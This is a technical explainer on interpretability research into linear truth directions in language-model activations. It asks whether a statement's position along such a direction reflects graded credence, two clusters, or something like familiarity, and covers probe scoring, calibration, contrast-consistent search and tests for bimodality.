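# Does position along a linear truth direction encode graded confidence?

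## What a truth direction is and what position along it could mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand. This list is called an activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. When researchers give a model many true and false statements, the activations for the true statements often lie to one side and those for the false statements to the other. A truth direction is a direction in this space along which the two groups separate.

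Every statement then has a position along that direction, expressed as a number. This number might measure the model's degree of confidence, in which case "Paris is in France" would be far out on the true side and a statement the model has only half learned would be nearer the middle. It might instead indicate only which of two groups a statement belongs to, or it could vary with something else, such as how often the topic came up in training.

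### How a statement gets its position

Researchers usually find a truth direction with a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The probe's only input is the activation, not the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person considering a claim believes it.

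The simplest probe takes only averaging. Let μ₊ be the average activation of the true statements and μ₋ that of the false ones. The difference θ = μ₊ − μ₋ points from false to true, and a probe with this direction is a difference-of-means probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call it a mass-mean probe. If m is the midpoint between the two averages, a statement with activation x has the projection

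t(x) = θ · (x − m) / ‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ is the norm, or length, of θ. The average true statement lands at +‖θ‖/2, the average false one at −‖θ‖/2, and the midpoint at 0. Many studies report a probe score instead, which is the projection after the S-shaped logistic function has squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1. The score has the range of a probability whatever the projection measures.

### Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements

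Marks and Tegmark used three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built their main datasets from templates. One set places cities in countries, another pairs Spanish words with English meanings, and others compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Further sets insert "not" or join two city statements with "and" or "or". They tried to keep everything except truth constant. For example, each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to their frequency in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true more often than the rest.

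To decide where in the model to look, they ran it on a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The swap had an effect at the city's name, at the last word of the claim and the full stop after it, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The effect at the end of the claim suggested that the model gathers information about the whole sentence there. So they read the activations at the full stop (at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model), this time giving the model each statement alone, with no request to judge it.

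Principal component analysis of the activations finds the directions along which they vary most, without using labels. In the two larger models, the top two components separated true statements from false ones in the template datasets. The separation also carried over between topics, since probes trained only on number comparisons in those models classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. Other experiments indicated that the probability of the text does not explain the separation, and that shifting activations along the direction changes the model's answers.

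Some pairs of datasets did not consistently share a truth direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the direction was the same for both. For city statements and their negations, the two directions in the 13-billion-parameter model were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned only in later layers. Whether there is a single truth direction therefore depends on the model and the layer.

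All of this concerns the two ends of the axis. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements that the models were very likely to understand, because they wanted to study how a model represents truth separately from what it knows. They also used a more varied dataset, CommonClaim, in which human raters had labelled statements as true, false or neither, but kept only the statements that the raters agreed were true or agreed were false. This removed the statements that might have landed in the middle. They acknowledge that their choice of statements also left them unable to distinguish truth from wide acceptance.

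Even if true and false statements lie at opposite ends of a direction, it doesn't follow that the positions between them represent degrees of confidence. A difference-of-means direction exists for any two groups of activations with different averages. The line from the average activation for French sentences to the average for German ones has a midpoint, but that point does not represent a half-French sentence. Even where a property does have degrees, the scale may be uneven. Marks and Tegmark avoided small numbers because an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, represents numbers in order of size along a line, but with a considerably wider gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty.

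### Why a direction might carry degrees

The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that models store properties as directions. In one common version, an activation is approximately a sum, ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + …, where each w is the direction of one feature of the text and each ρ is that feature's value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that use the term and found that they do not use it consistently.

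In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposed that two conditions make a representation linear. The first is composition as addition, which means the model represents two features together by adding their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, which means a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. If truth met the second condition, distance along the truth direction would measure the intensity of truth, though it is unclear what intensity would mean for truth.

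Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that for gradable properties such as loudness, weight and redness, the size of a feature's activation will correlate with how much of the property the described scene contains. For properties without degrees, they suggest, the size reflects how much the input provides evidence for the property or makes it salient. The claim that Baghdad is in China has no degrees of truth in the ordinary sense, so the size of a truth feature's activation would reflect evidence or salience. Evidence for a claim is close to what confidence ought to follow, but a claim can be highly salient, because it is shocking or much discussed, and still be doubtful.

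*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes presence-coding features, which are yes-or-no properties that a linear classifier can detect, from value-coding features, which are real numbers that a linear function of the activation can approximate. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained a small network to say in which compass direction one American city lies from another, and found that linear probes could recover the coordinates of held-out cities almost exactly (R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Keeping only the part of the representation that carried the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part lowered it to 22%. This shows that the network computes with those coordinates. The separation of true from false statements, by itself, establishes only presence coding.

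Value coding also fits poorly with treating intensity as scaling. Prieto and colleagues point out that scaling up a cosine gives a different cosine, possibly an impossible one, rather than a stronger instance of the same one. Probabilities have the same problem, since doubling 0.8 gives 1.6. Log odds, defined as the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, avoid it. They are 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99, and they grow without limit as p approaches 1, which makes them the natural unit if a straight, unbounded axis encodes confidence at all.

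*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) draws a similar distinction between features whose positive and negative cases a flat boundary can separate and features whose value a linear function can read off with small error on every input. The second kind is more useful to later layers, which can combine such features using logical "and" and "or". But if a yes-or-no feature meets this stricter standard, its readings must cluster tightly near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for degrees.

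It is also unclear where zero lies on a truth direction. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a feature's strength as a non-negative number that is zero when the feature is absent. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) allows that this number is sometimes "just presence or absence". A truth axis has falsehood at one end, so it does not obviously fit either description. If the model has a one-sided "true" feature, false statements and texts that make no claim (a greeting, a shopping list) could both be at zero. If the axis has two sides, the middle might contain claims to which the model assigns even odds, texts it has not assessed, or both.

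The midpoint that researchers measure is a convention, and Olah notes that a constant offset can shift the zero point of all features. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found such a shift when it applied a probe, fitted on plain text using Marks and Tegmark's protocol, to text in chat format. The direction still worked, but because the offset had changed, the study reports differences between positions instead of absolute values.

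### Credence, degree of truth and an observer's certainty

If a statement lands between the two groups, its position could reflect any of several quantities that people often confuse.

One possible meaning of position along a truth direction is credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. Nobody has grounds to favour this claim or its opposite, so the sensible credence is 0.5, even though the claim is either wholly true or wholly false.

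Degree of truth, by contrast, is a property of the claim. "The Earth is a sphere" is close to true but not exactly true, and someone who knows the planet's shape to the metre can be certain of that. The only thing they might be unsure of is whether "sphere" is a fair word for that shape.

Position along a truth direction could also indicate how certain an outside observer should be about the model's answer, which is different from the model's own confidence. A probe is well calibrated if about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 are positive. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on the forecasting model EF-8B estimated whether each of 3,020 forecasting attempts would prove correct. Its scores differed from the observed frequencies by 0.044 on average, while the model's stated confidence differed by 0.093. The probe was therefore the better guide to when the model would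 be right. But the model itself may not have the level of confidence that the probe reports, because its activations can contain signs that a question is difficult even if those signs play no part in how it weighs its answer.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Under the graded-credence hypothesis, a statement's projection onto the truth direction rises steadily with the model's credence in it. In the simplest version, the projection is proportional to the log odds. The two-cluster hypothesis holds that the model sorts statements into true and false, and that scatter within each cluster is unrelated to confidence. Positions would then form two separate peaks, with few statements between them.

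The last hypothesis is that distance from the midpoint tracks another quantity, even if the side still marks truth. That quantity could be familiarity, meaning how much the training data covered an entity or topic, whether or not the model learned the fact in question. It could also be the probability of the text or the salience of the claim. Another candidate is the length of the activation vector, since lengthening the vector changes its projection even if its direction stays the same. Models rescale activations to a standard length before using them (layer normalisation), so some of the distance that a probe measures may not affect what the model does next.

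The table takes familiarity as the example of another quantity.

| Statement | Graded credence | Two clusters | Distance tracks familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known truth: "Paris is in France" | Far out on the true side | In the true cluster | Far out on the true side |
| Known falsehood: "Paris is in Japan" | Far out on the false side | In the false cluster | Far out on the false side |
| Evenly balanced: "This fair coin will land heads" | At the midpoint | In either cluster, seldom between | Far out, on either side |
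| Unknown: a claim about an invented town | Wherever the base rate puts it | In either cluster, or in a third one | Near the midpoint |
| Partly true: "The Earth is a sphere" | Depends on how sure the model is that the claim counts as true | In either cluster | Far out, on either side |

The columns differ little for known truths and falsehoods, which make up most of the data behind truth directions. They differ more for the coin example, because a coin is very familiar but the outcome of a flip is very uncertain. If position reflects credence, the example should fall near the middle, whereas if it reflects familiarity, the example should fall farther out.

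Researchers often include "neither" statements, which are labeled neither true nor false, usually because they name invented things. If the axis carries credence, a statement that places an unheard-of town in Peru should lie well out on the false side, and its negation equally far out on the true side, because with nearly 200 countries to choose from, a sensible credence is far below 0.5. If such claims gathered at the midpoint instead, their position would fit low familiarity better than credence. They could also form a third cluster that happens to lie between the true and false ones.

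Averages can also mislead. If half of the evenly balanced claims fall into each cluster, their mean position is near zero, as graded credence predicts, even though almost none of the individual claims are there. Distinguishing two clusters from graded credence requires looking at the whole distribution. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset, so different hypotheses may hold for different combinations of these.

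### Why the answer matters for talk of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The requirements for accuracy and coherence explicitly differ depending on whether the supposed beliefs are on/off or graded.

On/off beliefs are accurate if many of them are true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Credences are accurate if they do well under a strictly proper scoring rule, where a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual credence. On/off beliefs are coherent if they are logically consistent, or nearly so, while credences are coherent if they satisfy the probability axioms, so that the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. On a log-odds axis, the claim and its negation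 would then have to lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero.

Uniformity requires that the same decoding work across subjects. For on/off beliefs, the true side only has to stay the same when the topic changes from cities to numbers. A credence scale also needs a given distance along the direction to mean the same confidence for both topics. Use requires that the model draw on the representation to produce its output. Researchers test this partly by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to an activation and seeing how the output changes. Steering need only flip the answer if the representation encodes on/off belief, but it should change the answer by degrees if the representation encodes credence. A representation that only separates true from false statements into two clusters could therefore meet all four criteria for on/off belief without providing credences.

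Some research depends on the stronger reading. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) treats the calibrated outputs of a three-class probe (true, false and neither) as belief probabilities in 12 models. It draws on the Lockean thesis, the view that believing a claim means having a high enough credence in it, and counts "neither" as suspended belief. It uses these probabilities to calculate how well each belief holds up when considered alongside other claims the model does not reject. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more, on average, when a user kept challenging them. This is good evidence that the probes detect something relevant to behaviour. But the beliefs compared were matched on their individual probabilities, so the result cannot show that those probabilities are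 credences.

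## How a probe turns position into a score

A probe score depends on the probe's training statements as well as on the activation, so a score of 0.88 is not necessarily a degree of belief, though it looks like one. Converting position to a score also distorts the middle of the axis, where the graded-credence and two-cluster hypotheses predict different results.

### From activation to score

Here z is a statement's projection onto the difference-of-means direction θ, with activations measured from the midpoint. The symbol m is now the distance from the midpoint to either group's average, so θ has length 2m.

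Marks and Tegmark convert position to a score with σ(θᵀx), where θᵀx is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function. The function equals 0.5 at u = 0, 0.88 at u = 2 and 0.98 at u = 4. Since θᵀx equals 2mz, the score is σ(2mz). This formula does not account for how widely the statements scatter around their averages, so the score depends on the units. If every number in every activation were ten times larger, 2mz would be a hundred times larger. The scores would move towards 0 and 1 even though the statements would be no easier to separate.

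Their corrected form, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), removes this dependence. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each label's average, so it describes how much statements with the same label vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which statements vary a lot for reasons other than truth. The result coincides with linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936. Marks and Tegmark use the corrected form for held-out statements from the training dataset and the plain form for other datasets. Because Σ⁻¹θ generally points in a different direction from θ, the two forms can give the same statement different positions as well as different scores.

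The corrected score has a simple interpretation if the positions in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation s. At position z, the density of true statements is proportional to exp(−(z − m)²/2s²) and that of false ones to exp(−(z + m)²/2s²). If the two groups are equally large, Bayes's theorem makes the odds of the label "true" equal to the ratio of these densities. Taking logarithms gives

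log odds = [(z + m)² − (z − m)²] / 2s² = 4mz / 2s² = 2mz/s²

The squared terms cancel, so the log odds are 2mz/s², a straight line that crosses zero at the midpoint. The logistic function converts the log odds to a probability, which makes the score σ(2mz/s²). If 90% of the statements were true instead of half, the log odds would be higher by 2.2 everywhere and the midpoint would score 0.9. If one group were more spread out than the other, the squared terms would not cancel and the log odds would follow a curve.

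This score is the probability of a label given only the position and the training set. Its derivation doesn't use the model's confidence. If the two-cluster hypothesis were right and the scatter within each cluster were pure noise, the scores would still run smoothly from 0 to 1 and could be perfectly calibrated. Intermediate scores alone are therefore not evidence of intermediate credences.

The score a probe gives an activation depends heavily on the labels used to train the probe, as Kumaran (2026) shows in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Kumaran trained two probes on the same activations of Gemma 4 31B, taken at the token just after the model had answered a question. One probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted whether the model would later commit to the answer or withhold it. The best AUROC was about 0.66 for correctness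 and 0.94 for commitment. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The directions for correctness and commitment were nearly perpendicular.

### One position, two scores

We can see how much the training set matters by keeping s = 1 and comparing a probe whose two averages are far apart (m = 4) with one whose averages are close together (m = 1).

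| | m = 4 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds at z = 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Score at z = 1 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |
| Positions that score between 0.1 and 0.9 | Within 0.27 of the midpoint | Within 1.1 of the midpoint |
| Share of statements in that band | About 1 in 11,000 | 52% |

A score of 0.9 corresponds to log odds of 2.2. Dividing by the slope 2m/s² gives the band's edges, 2.2/8 = 0.27 in one case and 2.2/2 = 1.1 in the other.

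With the well-separated training set, a statement at z = 1 is only a quarter of the way from the midpoint to the average true statement. It is three standard deviations short of that average, which is unusual for a true statement, but it scores 0.9997 because it would be far more unusual for a false one, at five standard deviations from the false average. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way to the true average raises the score by just 0.0003, a flattening called saturation. The score also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves, because the training set contains almost no statements in the gap between the clusters.

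Saturation can give the scores two peaks even when the positions have one peak or none. If new statements were spread evenly from z = −4 to z = +4, the m = 4 probe would score 93% of them below 0.1 or above 0.9. The effect also occurs when the less steep m = 1 probe scores its own training statements. Their positions form a single broad peak, because two equal bell curves merge into one when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Yet 48% of the statements score below 0.1 or above 0.9, and a histogram of the scores has a peak near each end. A test of whether truth comes in two clusters should therefore use the projections rather than the scores.

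### How training shapes the middle

Truth probes are trained almost entirely on clear cases labeled true or false. If the training set has no claims at 70% confidence, it provides no information about where such claims lie. Any curve that rises from 0 to 1 somewhere in the gap between the two classes fits the labels about equally well, so the steepness and location of the rise depend on the choice of method.

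Logistic regression, the most common alternative to averaging, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, which for a true statement is −log(score). If some direction separates the training statements perfectly, the loss never reaches a minimum, because doubling all the weights keeps every statement on its correct side and moves every score closer to its label. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights grow in proportion to log t, where t is the number of training steps, while their direction converges to the one that separates the groups by the widest margin. Since log t doubles between a thousand steps and a million, a statement with log odds of 2 after a thousand steps would have log odds of roughly 4 after a million, and its score would rise from 0.88 to 0.98 without any change in the language model.

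When a linear probe has more weights than there are statements, it can almost always separate two groups of statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. LLaMA-2-13B's activations contain 5,120 numbers for each token, so a probe needs 5,120 weights, while Marks and Tegmark's dataset of "larger than" statements has 1,980 entries.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that, when the labels contain noise, training to convergence leaves a calibration error that does not vanish as the data grow, whereas the probabilities approach the correct ones if training stops at the right moment. That moment depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. Stopping early resembles adding a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), so the strength of that penalty also affects how steep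 the score curve is. Measuring accuracy won't reveal a bad choice of stopping point or penalty, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the scores but leaves every statement on the same side of 0.5.

Logistic regression can also tilt the probe away from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The probe tilts to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. This helps the probe classify the training statements, but it no longer measures position along the model's truth direction.

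*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the method matters in practice. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on the same factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B: logistic regression, a small neural network, a difference-of-means probe and a support vector machine, which maximises the margin directly. They then applied the probes to question answering and summarisation. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved the probes' accuracy but sometimes made calibration worse. Calibration worsened for logistic regression on two datasets of questions about a given text, for the neural network on one of those datasets, and for the difference-of-means probe on summaries. Bao and colleagues suspect that the probes were overconfident.

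Their support vector machine did best on calibration in the main question-answering tests, and they credit part of this to Platt scaling. A support vector machine gives only a position, so Platt scaling fits the slope and offset of a logistic curve to positions with known labels. This can correct a curve that is too steep or too shallow, but it matches the scores to the frequency of true labels and does not measure the model's credence. Suppose a hundred statements share one position and seventy are true. Each gets a calibrated score of 0.7, even if the model is completely confident in all hundred and mistaken about thirty.

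Dies and colleagues tested whether the calibrated scores obey the rules of probability by comparing scores for single statements with scores for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". The scores were seldom exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. This is some evidence for treating the scores as probabilities, but it doesn't favour graded credence over two clusters, since scores of exactly 0 and 1 can satisfy the same rules.

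### A loss that penalises doubt

Some probes have a preference for the extremes built into their training. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without any labels. Each yes-no question appears in two versions, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a probability of truth to each version, p₊ and p₋, and training minimises the average of

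[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would make this term zero without distinguishing true claims from false ones. The second term rules out that solution because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

If the sensible credence in "Yes" is 0.7, scores of 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No" are consistent but have a loss of 0.09, while scores of 1 and 0 have no loss. Scores of 0.5 each have a loss of 0.25, the highest for any consistent pair. Burns and colleagues interpret the second term as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. That law holds for clear-cut questions, but it does not require anyone to be sure of the answer.

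CCS chooses only a direction, an offset and a slope, so it cannot move statements one at a time. The loss is therefore lower for steep slopes and for directions along which the activations already fall into two groups. If statements form two groups along a CCS direction, that is partly because the search selects for such directions. Burns and colleagues mainly tested whether CCS puts answers on the correct side. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for a bias towards one label. According to the research group EleutherAI, the method's performance can vary greatly between runs, datasets and models.

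### What a score of 0.5 can mean

A score of 0.5 naturally expresses even odds, but a probe can also produce it for reasons unrelated to the model's doubt. For example, CCS's final score for an answer of "Yes" is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, where p₊ and p₋ are the probe's scores for the question answered "Yes" and "No". This average is 0.5 when both scores are 0.5, but also when both are 0.95, in which case the probe has classified two contradictory answers as almost certainly true.

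Even a single score is ambiguous. A score at the midpoint may come from a claim the model treats as evenly balanced, a text it has not assessed, or a claim it is quite certain about but whose truth it represents along a direction the probe does not measure. The third case is realistic because the directions for city statements and their negations were perpendicular in some layers of LLaMA-2-13B. A negated statement could then lie far along its own direction but project near zero onto the other.

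An uninformative probe is the limiting case. As m shrinks to zero, 2mz/s² goes to zero at every position, so every statement scores 0.5. Bao and colleagues approached this case by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and training probes on the result. For statements about which class an animal belongs to, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. A well-calibrated probe of the random network would have to score nearly everything close to 0.5, but those scores would not mean that the network represented uncertainty about whether a salmon is a fish. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the ambiguity of scores near 0.5 with a probe that has a separate class for statements that are neither true nor false.

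### Three ways to encode a credence

Even if position follows credence, the spacing could take several forms. In a code that is linear in probability, equal steps along the axis correspond to equal steps in credence. In a code that is linear in log odds, equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor. A merely monotone code preserves only the order, so a higher credence lies farther out, but by no fixed amount. To make the codes comparable, the table sets the position to 0 for a credence of 0.5 and to 1 for a credence of 0.9.

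| Credence | Linear in probability | Linear in log odds | Merely monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.23 | 2.09 | Anywhere above 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.25 | 3.14 | Anywhere above the position for 0.99 |

If position encodes probability, complete certainty lies at 1.25, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 moves a statement by only about 0.02, which ordinary scatter would hide. If position encodes log odds, the same change moves it by 1.05, slightly farther than going from 0.5 to 0.9. Claims with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 are of little use for distinguishing the two codes, because log odds are nearly linear in probability over that range. A good test needs claims that warrant 99% and 99.9% confidence.

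The logistic function suits only the log-odds code. If a model uses the probability code and a researcher sets the slope so that a credence of 0.9 scores 0.9, a claim the model is completely certain of will score only 0.94. If the code is merely monotone, there may be no slope that makes the scores match the model's credences. AUROC cannot reveal the problem because, as Kumaran notes, it stays the same under any order-preserving transformation.

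One theoretical reason to expect position to encode log odds is that Bayesian updating adds a term for the strength of the evidence to the old log odds, and addition is easy for a network that adds vectors together. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for steering. It assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept vectors, and that a concept's log odds are a linear function of the activation, with weights that point along that concept's vector. Adding a multiple of the vector then changes the log odds by a proportional amount, so a push that raises a credence from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise a credence of 0.9 to about 0.99. Because the derivation assumes the linear link between activation and log odds, it shows what follows from a log-odds code but doesn't establish that a truth direction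 has one.

Some experimental evidence favours the probability code, though for a different kind of belief. It comes from hidden Markov models, processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the process can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers on such sequences and found that a linear function of their activations recovered these probabilities, including the fractal pattern they form. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found the same kind of structure in ordinary language models, including Qwen3.5-9B, as they read such sequences. For all but one process, the activations gave a better estimate of the hidden-state probabilities than the correct next-symbol probabilities or their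 logarithms did, so the activations contain more than a forecast of the next symbol.

These results make it plausible that a language model can hold graded beliefs in a linear form. But they concern a state that the model infers from its prompt, whereas a truth direction mostly separates claims learned in training. The scale also varied with the process's parameters, since a probe fitted to one setting worked poorly on dissimilar ones. And if most values are in the middle range, a good linear fit to probabilities does not rule out that the model encodes log odds instead.

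### Testing for a continuum

To check whether positions form a continuum, first plot a histogram of projections with one entry for each statement. The statements should come from outside the probe's training set, because a probe with more weights than examples can split its training examples into two tight groups whatever their labels. Burns and colleagues illustrate CCS with a histogram of the final scores for questions from the training set. This is a reasonable picture of what the method does, but it can't show whether the model's representation is graded, because the loss penalises intermediate scores, the logistic function pushes scores towards 0 and 1, and the probe was trained on those questions.

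Hartigans' dip test gives a number for how far a histogram departs from a single peak. It uses the cumulative distribution F, which gives the fraction of statements at or below each position. *Z-Dip* (2025) states the definition as

Dip(F) = inf over G of sup over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

where G ranges over every distribution with a single peak. In other words, one finds the single-peaked distribution that comes closest to the data and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The classical test then compares the gap with the values expected by chance for that number of statements.

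Another approach is to fit mixture models to the positions, first with one bell curve and then with two, and compare the fits by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts a penalty for the extra parameters. Ashman's D measures how distinct the two fitted curves are. When they have equal spread, D is the distance between their centres divided by their standard deviation, or 2m/s in the notation above. *CuBAS* (2026), which uses D to check for two groups in a different setting, gives 2 as the classical threshold but adopts 2.6 to avoid mistaking a single heavy-tailed peak for two groups. The m = 4 example has D = 8, while the m = 1 example has D = 2, the value at which two equal curves merge into one peak. At or below this value, the dip test cannot find the clusters, however many statements are used.

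*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) applied the dip test and a rule based on BIC to simulated data from graded and two-state processes. The dip test never found more than one peak in the 12,000 graded datasets, but it did so in only 18 of the 600 two-state datasets. The BIC rule chose two bell curves in 412 of the two-state datasets, but also in 5,577 of the graded ones, all from settings where the items varied in kind or the distribution was skewed. These rates apply to the simulations and would differ for truth probes. Still, failing to find a second peak with the dip test is weak evidence for a continuum, and a better fit with two bell curves than with one is weak evidence for two clusters.

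Unequal group sizes can also make a second peak hard to detect. In *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026), the dip test did not detect a second peak along one direction (p = 0.234), while Silverman's test, which measures how much smoothing it takes to leave one peak, did (p < 0.002). The same could happen with a set of statements that is 90% true.

Two clear peaks would not refute graded credence either. If a model is sure about nearly all the statements in a set, its credences lie close to 0 and 1, so few statements will fall in the middle of the axis even if it is perfectly graded. If position encodes probability, the peaks would be even sharper, because all credences above 0.99 fall within a tiny stretch of the axis. The test is informative only if the statements warrant credences across the whole range.

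The test also has to examine individual statements, because claims split evenly between two clusters have an average position near the midpoint. Their spread distinguishes them from claims that are all near the midpoint. If the clusters are centered at +4 and −4, each with a standard deviation of 1, fifty claims from each have an overall standard deviation of about 4.1, whereas claims centered on the midpoint with the same scatter would have a standard deviation of about 1. A group average of +2 could come from a hundred claims halfway between the midpoint and the true cluster, or from seventy-five claims in the true cluster and twenty-five in the false one. Averaging one claim over several wordings carries the same risk, because a claim that switches sides when rephrased will have an average position near the midpoint.

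## How a model could compute truth, and whether the computation has degrees

Whether position along a truth direction can have degrees depends partly on how a model computes that position. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible mechanism in a transformer small enough to analyse by hand. The model compares the attribute it has memorised for a subject with the attribute in the text, and the result of that comparison becomes a truth direction.

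### Why prediction would reward tracking truth

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so it favors representing truth only if that helps with prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that it does help, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

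For evidence from real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels 112,276 mentions of events according to whether the text presents the event as having happened. They took 71,274 mentions from the training portion, all with labels that expressed certainty. About 2.1% of these were labelled as certainly not having happened. If such mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both have this label 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

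This is weak evidence about falsehood, because the annotators judged each event from the text alone. In "The army did not attack the city", the attack counts as an event that certainly did not happen, even if the sentence is true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, not that false statements do. The clustering is also modest, since the chance that an article denies an event rises from about 2% to about 4% once it has denied another.

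### A world of four-token texts

Ravfogel and colleagues studied the hypothesis on artificial texts to avoid the complications of real ones. Each text has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. If the subjects are countries and the attributes are capitals, "France Paris Italy Rome" is a true text. Each subject has exactly one correct attribute, written g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from the full list, so a false text might read "France Rome Italy Madrid".

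A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge on the second attribute. It should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over all the others. A model that has checked the first pair can be nearly certain of the correct attribute after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. With many attributes, the average saving approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

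bits per text. This is one full bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

### Comparing the memorised attribute with the one in the text

The simplest version of the model has one layer, and each token has its own input coordinate, e, and output coordinate, u. Input coordinates record which tokens the model has read. Output coordinates determine its prediction, so a larger value on u_Paris makes "Paris" a more probable next token. At each position, the model applies a matrix W to the vectors of the tokens so far, averages the results and adds the average to the current token's vector. It then normalises the sum to length 1. Training changes only W.

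After training, W had a clear structure. Leaving aside terms for the positions of the tokens, it turned a subject and an attribute into

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

where the four coefficients are positive and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs. In other words, a subject adds its memorised attribute to the output and subtracts itself from the input. An attribute does the reverse, adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting itself from the output.

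The sum of the two lines is a comparison vector, which is easiest to follow with all four coefficients equal to 1. For "France Paris" it is

(−e_France + u_Paris) + (e_France − u_Paris) = 0

and for "France Rome" it is

(−e_France + u_Paris) + (e_Italy − u_Rome).

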